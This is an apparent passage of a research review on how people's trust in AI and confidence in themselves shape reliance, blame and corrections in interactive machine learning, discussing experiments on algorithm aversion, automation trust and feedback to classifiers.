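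Research on advice offers stronger evidence of misplaced self-blame. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied how people's confidence changed as they had good and bad experiences with an AI's suggestions. Participants' confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted a suggestion. They often wrongly blamed themselves and kept relying on an AI that performed poorly. The researchers describe a vicious cycle in which people who accept bad advice and blame themselves for the result become less confident in themselves, and so more likely to accept bad advice again.

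The same could happen in interactive machine learning if a failed correction made the user less willing to try another. This experiment did not test that, because the participants were deciding whether to take advice and had not tried to change the AI.

People also accept more responsibility for a shared mistake when their partner is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 participants read about a harmful mistake by a two-member team at a bank, such as discrimination against loan applicants. The cause was ambiguous. In the last experiment, participants who imagined themselves on the team rated their own responsibility at about 56 out of 100 with an AI partner and 45 with a human partner. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that an AI has less autonomy than a person.

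A user can feel responsible in this sense without thinking their own answer was wrong. A loan officer, for example, can believe that the AI made the mistake and still feel responsible for failing to catch it. A user who feels responsible for catching a model's mistakes might check it more carefully, but one who thinks their own corrections are bad might stop making them.

Outside observers blame a human more for an AI's mistake when the human merely had the option of taking control, according to Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. Interactive machine learning always gives the user such an option, so it may encourage the same judgement. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who judged examples of AI misbehaviour often faulted the user, and the more experienced ones frequently pointed to poor prompting.

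People shift more of the blame to the AI when it appears to have made the harmful choice itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts after a user told it to make money. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. An ignored correction is hard to place between these cases because the user chose the correction but the model determined its effect.

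An experiment on teaching a robot is closer to the correction loop, and most of its participants did not seem to blame themselves. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (2016), eleven people taught a robot to dance the Hokey Pokey, and the robot made mistakes. Nine still believed they had been good teachers. Four explained that they had been patient, but this doesn't show whom they blamed for any particular mistake. Five said the robot's spoken feedback had made them think it understood, until it went wrong.

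### What it would take to show overtrust

To show that users wrongly defer to a model, a researcher has to know who was right each time. This is difficult with topic models because there are many reasonable ways to sort a set of complaints. A researcher can instead use documents with known categories, as Kumar and colleagues did in their simulations, and ask participants to recover those categories, so that each correction can be judged sound or unsound.

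Before each correction, participants would estimate how likely the correction was to be right and how likely the model's current output was to be right. The program would randomly carry out some corrections and ignore others. Participants could then repeat, change or drop an ignored correction, and explain what they thought had gone wrong.

The random choice matters because an ordinary topic model is more likely to resist corrections that the documents do not support, so a user who starts to doubt a correction after it fails may have learned something true about the model. In the experiment, a failure would give participants no such reason for doubt, but they would need to be told this or have enough practice to discover it. Otherwise their doubts could be reasonable given what they knew.

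Suppose the program ignores 40 corrections from each of two hypothetical users, and half of those corrections are sound.

| | User C | User D |
|---|---|---|
| Sound corrections dropped, of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Unsound corrections dropped, of 20 | 16 | 16 |
| All corrections dropped, of 40 | 30 | 20 |

Both users often give way when the model ignores a correction. D drops 20 of the ignored corrections, which is half of them, and 16 of those 20 were unsound. C drops the same number of unsound corrections, but also 70% of the sound ones. An observer who did not know which corrections were sound would see that C gave way more often, but could not tell whether C was too deferential or D too stubborn.

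The ratings would help explain C's behaviour. The model's output was right in half of these cases, and so were C's corrections. If C had given the model a 90% chance of being right, overtrust would be a likely cause. If C had judged the model accurately but given their own corrections only a 20% chance of being right, too little self-confidence would be the more likely cause. C might also have judged both correctly and dropped the corrections because repeating them was tedious. Paying participants for accuracy, or having them sort documents they cared about, would make that less likely.

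## Weighing trust in the model against confidence in oneself

When a model doesn't respond to a correction, the user can trust the model or their own judgment. Research on industrial automation suggests that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand. John Lee and Neville Moray developed this rule in work published between 1992 and 1994, and other researchers have since tested it with AI systems that answer questions, plan trips and write text.

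### The pasteurization plant

The doctoral dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants operated the plant and could use three automatic controllers or do the same work by hand. Lee introduced faults and tracked the operators' ratings of their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

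In the first experiment, a fault lowered trust gradually over several trials. In the second, Lee predicted the operators' choices with a time-series model, which accounts for how values change over time. The model combined trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each operator, and explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults.

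Lee and See conclude from this work that trust and reliance have inertia. Suppose an operator leaves a pump on automatic control 80% of the time. After a fault, their ratings would justify only 30%, but their use of the controller moves only 40% of the way toward that level on each trial. It falls to 60%, then 48%, then about 41%, so for several trials they rely on the controller more than their ratings justify.

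Because of the fixed biases, two operators with identical ratings could use the controllers to different extents. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Because the model includes the biases, its good fit doesn't show how much trust and self-confidence explain on their own.

Small differences between operators can also grow. Lee and See point out that an operator who runs a pump by hand can't see how the automatic controller would have performed, so low trust has little chance to recover. An operator who uses the controller sees it work and trusts it more. Over time, one operator may run the pump entirely by hand while the other leaves it entirely to the controller. Trust can recover more easily in a correction loop, because a topic model displays its word lists whether or not the user accepts them. A distrustful user can still see the model improve, as long as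 they keep looking.

### Slow updating and carry-over between tasks

The most detailed recent test is *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In it, 240 adults in the United States judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 decisions in total. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI answer, without seeing its answer first. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves.

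The "AI" was a script that the researchers wrote to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did the three tasks in different orders.

To judge whether people learned from what they saw, Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Their benchmark treats a person's starting belief as a record of imaginary past answers:

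change in belief = (outcome − previous belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, n is the number of imaginary answers, and t is the number of real answers seen so far, including the latest. Someone who starts at 60% with an n of 10 is treated as having already seen six right answers and four wrong ones. If the AI's first real answer is wrong, the record becomes six right out of 11, and the belief should fall by 5.5 points to 54.5%.

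The researchers worked out n by asking participants in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The person in the example would say about 64% and 55%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark (0.52), so this person would drop about three points after a wrong answer instead of 5.5. The benchmark itself depends partly on how far participants expected to move. Their predictions were probably rough, and random errors in them would push this ratio below 1 even if people updated perfectly.

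A user who updates slowly will underestimate a model that has improved. Suppose the same user corrects a model until it is right 90% of the time, and nine of its next ten outputs are right. The benchmark belief rises to 15 out of 20, or 75%, while a user who updates half as fast reaches 67.5%. Even the benchmark rises too slowly here, because it weights old and new outputs equally, which makes sense only if the model's accuracy never changes. A user whose corrections keep changing the model should give older outputs less weight.

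With enough feedback, people can learn to allow for an AI's misleading confidence scores. In the experiments in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants got better at this over many trials, even when a higher score meant that the AI was less likely to be right.

People also seem to react late in competition. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players had two AI teammates. On some questions, an AI could answer without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. A team could prevent this by "muting" the AI for the rest of the game. In hindsight, 73% of these decisions came after the best moment to mute, while 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. Late muting doesn't prove that the players learned slowly, because they could not know that an AI was unreliable until it had made some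 mistakes. Muting too early also deprived the team of the AI's correct answers.

Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs carried over from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief about three points higher in the next. Some of this carry-over may simply reflect that certain people are optimistic about AI in general. It almost disappeared when the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, although this check had just two observations per person.

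The order of the tasks gives better evidence, because the researchers controlled it. Participants who had just seen the AI answer 90% of the picture questions correctly started the next task about five points more optimistic than those who had just seen it answer 30% of the grammar questions correctly. So there is probably a small carry-over. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict, because the same assistant did all three tasks and participants could not know that its accuracy in one was unrelated to its accuracy in another.

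Lee and See review experiments on industrial controllers in which a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar but independent ones. The results may differ because the controllers were separate devices, while participants in the newer study dealt with a single assistant. A mail filter also looks like a single system, although it may handle newsletters much better than emails from the bank.

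### How the two beliefs combine

Biswas and colleagues then estimated how both beliefs affected the decision to let the AI answer. They used logistic regression, which works in log-odds: the logarithm of the chance of delegating divided by the chance of not delegating. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero. With each belief on a scale from 0 to 1, belief in the AI had a coefficient of 1.92 and self-confidence one of −1.54. (A summary in the paper's introduction says that self-confidence had no effect once the researchers controlled for belief in the AI, but the results show a clear one.)

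The table applies these coefficients to someone who starts with a 50% chance of delegating.

| Change | Log-odds | Chance of delegating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Belief in the AI rises by 20 points | 0.2 × 1.92 = 0.384 | 59% |
| Self-confidence rises by 20 points | 0.2 × −1.54 = −0.308 | 42% |
| Both rise by 20 points | 0.384 − 0.308 = 0.076 | 52% |

Read strictly, Lee and Moray's rule implies that if a person trusts the AI and themselves equally, and their trust in the AI then rises by 20 points, they should delegate every time. The participants' chance of delegating rose by only nine points, so the rule describes a tendency rather than a strict threshold. The last row fits the rule better, because the two increases nearly cancel out. Belief in the AI has the larger coefficient, but the estimates are so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance.

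As in the pasteurization plant, general attitudes also mattered. People who were more inclined to trust automation started with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. They also delegated more often than others who held the same belief about its accuracy.

People also weigh their confidence in an AI against their confidence in themselves when deciding whether to ask it for written advice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI, and could then press a button to see a plan written by GPT-4. They pressed it for 81% of the events. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI raised the log-odds of asking for the plan by 1.64, and the same increase in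 self-confidence lowered them by 1.68.

The two beliefs therefore mattered about equally in this study, whereas Chong and colleagues found that only self-confidence mattered. The balance probably varies with the task. Confidence was much less closely related to what people did with the advice than to whether they asked for it. Colombatto and colleagues scored each plan's similarity to the AI's text from 0 to 1, and a one-standard-deviation difference in either kind of confidence was associated with a difference of only 0.02 or 0.03 in the score. More than half of the plans written with advice scored above 0.8.

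In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. Like users who correct a model, the students had already committed to an answer. When the AI's answer differed from their own, they adopted it 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 35.9% at the highest. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and it covers only 206 disagreements.

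### When the rule leads to the wrong choice

People can follow the rule and still choose badly, because either belief may be wrong. Cohen's students got only 37% of the puzzles right on their own, yet rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average. The screen showed them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Cohen and colleagues caution that confident students who rejected the AI's answer were not necessarily showing good judgement, since rejecting it helps only when the AI is wrong.

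Lee and See describe an older experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Interactive machine learning can create a similar situation, because the model learns from the user's corrections.

Because the choice depends on the difference between the two beliefs, errors in them can cancel out. A user who overrates both the model and themselves by 15 points will still side with whichever is more accurate. Correcting only one error can therefore make results worse. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time but believes it is 85%, and the model is right 80% of the time but the user believes it is 90%. The user follows the model and gets 80% of cases right. If they learn the model's true accuracy, they will switch to their own answers and get only 70% right. *Delegation and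 Verification Under AI* (2026) makes a related point with a formal model of a worker who decides whether to use AI. A worker who underestimates the AI loses some of its benefits, but the error can also protect them from delegating too much.

Users who know how accurate they and the model are on average can still trust the wrong one in a particular case. If a user is right 90% of the time, a model is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, then at least one of them is right in 98% of cases. A user who always trusts their own judgement, because it is more accurate on average, is right in only 90%. To do better, they have to recognise cases where they are wrong and the model is right.

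The trivia teams did this very well. On another type of question, each team gave an answer, saw the answers and explanations of its two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, while a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. At least one of the three answers was right in 81.2% of cases. The final answers were right in 81.7%, because teams sometimes worked out a correct answer that neither they nor the AIs had proposed. When a team had no answer or wasn't confident in its own, it adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in about three quarters of those cases. These players had advantages over most users: they knew the game well, could talk to each other and could see whether the two AIs agreed.

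The rule also leaves out effort. People who expect to save time may delegate a task even when they trust themselves to do it better. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much time and effort AI saves them on simple tasks, and that using AI makes this misjudgement worse.

### People who misjudge their own ability

If the rule is right, people who overrate themselves should reject too much good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people, who answered logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right, and the researchers compared each estimate with the actual score.

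| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which discusses how AI affects people's self-assessment, cites the study for this conclusion. However, the way the researchers formed the groups makes it hard to tell whether overestimating oneself caused the underreliance or resulted from it. Suppose two people each estimate that they got four questions right. One accepts a piece of good advice and scores four, so their estimate is correct. The other rejects the same advice and scores three, which makes them an "overestimator". Both have the same opinion of themselves, and rejecting the advice produced the overestimate.

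The grouping would also help explain why the people who underestimated themselves had the best results, because among people who make the same estimate, those who score highest are the ones who underestimated.

Changing people's opinion of themselves would be a better test. Some of He's participants went through a tutorial that pointed out their mistakes, and their estimates became more accurate. But neither those who had overestimated themselves nor those who had underestimated themselves significantly changed how often they switched to the AI's answer. The groups had only 50 and 37 people, so the study may have missed an effect. It is therefore only suggestive evidence that misjudging oneself causes misplaced reliance. Ma and colleagues provide stronger evidence. After finding correlations, they ran a further experiment in which they improved the calibration of participants' self-confidence.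 These participants relied on the AI more rationally than those who had no such help, and performed better with it.

Gor and colleagues found that a team's skill at trivia did not predict how well it used AI. Some strong teams relied on their AI teammates too little, some weak teams relied on them too much, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting AIs, and the exception was a strong team that muted them too readily. Overconfidence might explain this, but good players also have better reasons to trust themselves, and nine teams are too few to separate the two explanations.

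### What a single choice leaves out

In most of these experiments, people made a separate choice about each answer and the AI stayed the same. Biswas and colleagues chose this design deliberately, noting that when people refine an AI's output over several turns, it becomes harder to say what counts as a piece of evidence or as a decision to delegate. They also showed participants the correct answer after every round, whereas a user who corrects a topic model or a mail filter usually sees only whether the model did what they wanted.

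Such a user also needs confidence that they can steer the model, which the rule does not mention. They may be certain that a word is in the wrong place but doubt that they can get the model to move it. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants separately how confident they were in the AI's information and in working with the AI. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers merged them, but participants could not change the prompt, so they had no chance to steer the AI. In the topic-modelling system that barely responded to reordering, a user might reasonably give up on a good correction even if they did not trust the model at all.

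Trust and self-confidence are also harder to separate in a correction loop. Users who discover that many of their past corrections were wrong should trust themselves less, but they should also trust the model less, because it has learned from those corrections. An AI's advice can in turn raise people's confidence in themselves, as Colombatto and colleagues found in a second experiment.

A user who can undo a correction doesn't have to decide in advance whether their own judgment or the model's output is more likely to be right. They can try the correction, look at the result and undo it if it doesn't help, as one participant in the 2018 topic-modelling study did.

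If the model ignores a correction, the user can apply Bayes' rule to work out how much less confident to be in it. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a correction, and the model ignores 20% of sound corrections and 50% of unsound ones. Out of 100 such corrections, the model would ignore 16 of the 80 sound ones and 10 of the 20 unsound ones. Since 16 of the 26 ignored corrections are sound, the user should now be about 62% sure, so the correction is still more likely right than wrong. Users rarely know how often a model ignores sound corrections, but they can get a rough estimate by making a few they are certain about and counting how many it ignores.

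## Distrust after seeing and fixing errors

Correcting a model requires close attention to its mistakes, which may lower a user's trust more than the mistakes justify. In experiments on forecasting and image recognition, people lost trust in a system after seeing it make mistakes, and in one experiment they trusted it less when they had to fix the mistakes themselves. Users in the 2018 topic-model study did not show this distrust.

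### Betting against the better forecaster

The best-known evidence comes from forecasting, where people watched a model without correcting it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with about 2,400 people. In the first, participants played admissions officers and used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

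The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions and the true results, another made 15 predictions and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for ten more students, and earned $1 for each counted prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

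The model's predictions for those ten students were off by 22 percentiles on average, while the participants' were off by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than they did. The same thing happened when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions, so pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain it.

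The airline result is fairly secure because the researchers, who had seen weaker results in similar earlier studies, repeated the experiment with 1,036 people. Among participants who had seen the model perform better, the effect was not statistically significant in the first version, which had 410 people, but it was significant in the repeat.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistakes. In the student task, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own predictions stayed near 2.6 whatever they had seen.

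The participants' numerical estimates support this conclusion less clearly. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no predictions thought the model would place 30 of the 50 states exactly and that they would place 17. People who had seen only the model's results expected it to place 15, and people who had seen only their own results expected to place 8. These estimates were about half those of the first group but still far too high, since the true figures were 6 for the model and 2 for the participants. Estimates of average error did show the asymmetry. People who had seen both sets of results estimated larger errors for the model than people who had seen neither (6.5 ranks against 5.1), while the two groups' estimates of their own errors were about the same.

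The participants probably did not trust the model less than it deserved. In the student task, those who had watched only the model believed it came within five percentiles 28% of the time, but the bonuses it would have earned imply a true rate of about 18%. They overrated the model, though by less than people who had never seen it, who estimated nearly 50%. They misjudged how the model compared with them, since their own predictions came that close only 14% of the time.

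The choices also don't quite follow Lee and Moray's rule that people rely on whichever they trust more. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially after seeing the model perform. In the larger airline experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. Seeing a model err seems to make some people less willing to rely on it in a way that their ratings don't capture.

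Self-confidence still affected whether people chose the model. In one experiment, the researchers paid some participants for predictions within 20 percentiles of the correct answer instead of five. The easier target raised people's confidence in their own predictions from 2.67 to 3.20, left their confidence in the model about the same, and made them less likely to choose it.

### The effect of a little control

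Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a way to make people accept an imperfect model. In a working draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (the final version appeared in 2018), they told participants a model's average error and asked whether they wanted to use its forecasts or their own. Some participants could use the model's forecasts only unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits. The table shows the share who chose the model.

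| Task | No changes allowed | Limited change to every forecast | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| States' airline passengers, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Students' test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | Not tested |

Participants were about as likely to choose the model when they could move each forecast by two percentiles as when they could move it by ten. The model's forecasts of test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so changes of two percentiles could at best reduce the average error to 15.5. Participants moved forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles when they were allowed two, and by 5 when they were allowed ten.

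Large changes could undo the benefit. In the airline task, people who could rewrite ten forecasts chose the model as often as people with the tighter limit, but they performed no better than people who could change nothing. Some had changed the model's forecasts by a large amount.

These participants made their choice before using the model. A fourth experiment, with 818 people, examined what happened after people had used it. For ten students, half the participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Everyone then learned the average error of the forecasts they had submitted. Only those who could not adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate. For the next ten students, 12% of this group chose to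 use the model unchanged, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it.

Being able to adjust the forecasts seems to have protected the model's reputation, but the comparison has a flaw. The participants who could not change the forecasts never tried the task, so they could not discover how hard it was. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that this may be why the other participants thought better of the model. The participants who made adjustments were also judging forecasts that were partly their own. When they learned that these were off by 18 or 20 percentiles, they could blame themselves for part of the error, and the 2015 experiments suggest that people forgive human errors more easily than a model's.

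Adjusting a forecast also differs from correcting a model in interactive machine learning. In these experiments, each adjustment changed one forecast to the number the participant entered and left the model unchanged, so participants could not have seen a correction fail or spread to other outputs.

### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people showed the opposite preference, following advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They did so even though they could not see how the algorithm worked. They also gave too little weight to advice in general, so they may have underused algorithms despite preferring them.

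Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure reliance. Logg and colleagues used the weight of advice, which records how far a person moves towards the advice after giving a first answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This measure captures partial use of advice, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues usually asked people to choose either the model's forecasts or their own for a whole series.

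The two measures can make the same population look quite different. In the first experiment on control, only 32% of people chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Another group saw the forecasts and could use them as they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who never saw the forecasts. Seeing the forecasts therefore seems to have closed about 56% of the gap, which is a large effect for a model that most people in the first group did not choose. The figure is rough because it compares two groups instead of measuring how much each person changed their answer.

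Another likely difference is whether people had seen the model perform. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen it perform were more confident in it than in themselves, which fits algorithm appreciation. After people had seen its results, they were about equally confident in both. But seeing errors can't explain every refusal, since more than half of those who could use the model only without changes turned it down after just being told its average error.

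For interactive machine learning, the findings on trust after people have used a system matter more. A person may expect a mail filter to work well when they install it, but everyone who corrects one has seen it make mistakes.

### Experts who overrule a model that is right

Logg's participants were lay people, and professionals may be harder to persuade. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. They also cite a survey of 149 professional forecasters in fields from cosmetics to banking. Many of them ignored statistical forecasts or gave them too little weight. Among 240 firms in another survey, those that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors. Better-run firms may be more likely to use algorithms, though, so we can't tell from that survey how much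 accuracy the others lost by ignoring them.

Similarly, doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment often rejected an assistant's correct diagnoses when these differed from their own. But rejecting correct outputs does not by itself show that an expert trusts a model too little.

If a person is right 90% of the time and a model 80% of the time, as before, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 26 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The person will be right in 18 of these cases and the model in eight. An expert with no other information would be sensible to keep their own answer every time, and would then reject all eight correct outputs despite judging both their own accuracy and the model's correctly. To show distrust, a researcher needs to know how accurate the expert is alone, or whether the expert had reason to doubt their own answer in those eight cases.

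Experts may also know things the model doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues describe a 2009 study of supply-chain companies in which experts adjusted the forecasts of statistical models. Their large adjustments reduced the error, but their many small ones did not help. An expert who has heard about a cancelled order has good reason to change a forecast a lot, while someone who changes every number by a few percent is probably reacting to a vague feeling that it looks wrong. The limit that worked best with lay forecasters allowed only a small change to every forecast, so it would have blocked the experts' useful adjustments.

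### Fixing the boxes

In the forecasting experiments, participants either watched a model or changed single forecasts. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, came closer to testing the correction loop. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system appeared to draw boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves to control the errors. There were 18 errors in total, each either a missed face or a box around something else.

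All participants judged whether the system got each photograph right. About half also fixed its errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from its corrections, and made the group wait 45 seconds between rounds while the system supposedly did so. The corrections actually had no effect. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

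Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who fixed the system's errors trusted it less and estimated its accuracy to be lower than people who only judged the photographs, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it seemed to improve in response to their corrections, and less if their corrections seemed to have no effect. The differences between the groups were small. Fixing errors accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in estimated accuracy.

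Participants noticed the changes in accuracy. Those who saw the system improve said so, and were more likely than those who saw constant accuracy to believe it was using their corrections properly. Even so, the researchers found no sign that improvement raised trust.

The researchers' explanation is that fixing an error makes it easier to remember. Both groups had to spot the errors, but only the fixers did extra work, and only on photographs where the system had failed. However, the researchers did not test memory, and they mention that participants may simply have found drawing boxes a nuisance. The groups also differed in what they had been told about learning and in whether they had to wait, so the result cannot be attributed to fixing alone.

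### The same task with the explanations separated

Honeycutt and colleagues addressed this problem in the first of their three 2026 experiments. They again compared people who fixed boxes with people who only judged photographs, but within each group they told half that the system was learning and half that it was not. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% for all 107 participants. The table shows the effect of fixing errors alongside the 2020 result. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if fixing had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

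| Measure | 2020 experiment, 153 people | First experiment of 2026, 107 people |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower among fixers (p < 0.01) | No significant difference (reported p = 0.050) |
| Trust | Lower among fixers (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Perceived change over the rounds | No significant difference | More negative among fixers (p < 0.05) |

The two main findings of the 2020 experiment did not reach significance in 2026. The only significant difference in 2026 was on a measure where the earlier experiment had found none. The result for estimated accuracy was very close to the significance threshold. The test statistic in the paper corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057, slightly above the reported one.

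The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". This describes the 2020 experiment, since system accuracy never changed in the new one. The introduction also presents lower trust and lower perceived accuracy as results of the new experiment, but that experiment's statistics do not support this.

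None of this refutes the earlier result, because a smaller experiment can easily miss a small effect. The 2026 experiment also isn't an independent check, because the researchers reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups. They collected new data only from people who fixed boxes and weren't told that the system was learning, and from people who judged photographs and were told that it was. So the evidence that fixing errors lowers trust still comes mainly from one experiment.

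In the new experiment, telling people that the system was using their input to learn made no significant difference to trust or to either measure of accuracy. Estimates of accuracy fell from the first round to the third across the whole sample, including people who fixed nothing.

### Photographs and textbooks

In the other two experiments, which used texts, the estimates rose. A naive Bayes classifier decided whether passages came from a history textbook or a computer science textbook, and displayed the five words that contributed most to its decision. To create recognisable mistakes, the researchers altered the model to treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history. Participants saw three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier got 80% right in each.

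The researchers told one group that it was doing quality control and that the system would not learn from it. A second group corrected the classifications and rated the five words, and a third also edited the list of words. The first study had 144 crowdworkers. The researchers repeated it with 94 computing students and varied the order of the passages, in case the original order had made the system seem to improve.

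The kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy in either experiment, yet participants came to believe the system was improving. The round accounted for about 17% of the variation in accuracy estimates in the first text experiment and 4.5% in the second. The order of the passages may therefore have exaggerated the trend without creating it, although the change from crowdworkers to students could also have contributed to the difference between the experiments.

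Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast with the photographs to subjectivity. A face is either in the box or not, so the user is only correcting the system's errors. The best five words for a passage are partly a matter of opinion, so a user who edits them may feel that they are teaching the system to choose words as they would.

This explanation doesn't fit well with the pattern of changes in people's estimates. Estimates rose in all three text groups, including the people who gave the system no feedback and so couldn't have taught it anything. They fell among people who only judged photographs. Most of the trend probably came from the material rather than from correcting errors. For example, a missed face is obvious, while a reader may need a few rounds to learn why a passage about computer architecture was classified as history. The keywords could also have made the errors seem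 more reasonable.

The researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly and that the text system explained itself more than the image system did. The tasks also differed in length and in what participants had to read. In both kinds of task, the classification had a right answer, and only the choice of keywords was open to opinion.

The abstract goes further and states that people came to distrust the image system over time and to trust the text system too much. Participants' estimates of accuracy changed over time, but they answered the trust questionnaire only once, after the last round, so the experiments do not show whether their trust changed too.

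### Explanations that users cannot answer

In two experiments with an e-mail classifier, Renner separated the effect of seeing a model's reasoning from the effect of being able to respond to it. In each, 180 people imagined they were deciding whether to use the classifier to sort their boss's messages about hockey and baseball. They looked through 20 messages, each with the model's label. Half the participants also saw the three words that had influenced the model most. Some could give no feedback, some confirmed or corrected each label, and some suggested three words for the model to use. The model did not change during the session, but Renner told those who gave feedback that it would be updated afterwards.

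The first model had learned from only 16 messages and was right about 76% of the time. Seeing its reasoning made people more frustrated and less trusting, while giving feedback had the opposite effect. The unhappiest participants were therefore those who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback.

Explanations raised frustration by a similar amount whether or not people could give feedback. Renner had predicted that the frustration would come from seeing flaws and being unable to do anything about them. Judging by participants' comments, the flaws themselves were frustrating, and one person complained that the model often hadn't highlighted the best words. Being able to give feedback made up for some of this annoyance but didn't remove its cause.

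When Renner repeated the experiment with a model that was right 94% of the time, average frustration fell from 3.9 to 2.6 out of 7, and neither explanations nor feedback affected it significantly. But people who had to suggest words without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback. Renner suggests that users may not want to give detailed help when they can't see why the model needs it. The participants' suggested words would have raised this model's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with almost ten points for the weaker model.

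Many people expected the model to improve without any help. In the first experiment, 47% of those who gave no feedback thought it would do better on the next messages, compared with 59% of those who corrected labels and 76% of those who suggested words. Renner also showed participants a message the model had got wrong earlier and asked how it would label the message now. Of the 60 people who had given no feedback, 53% thought it would get the message right. Some wrote that the model would learn from its mistakes, and one wrote that such programs "get better as they function and learn algorithms".

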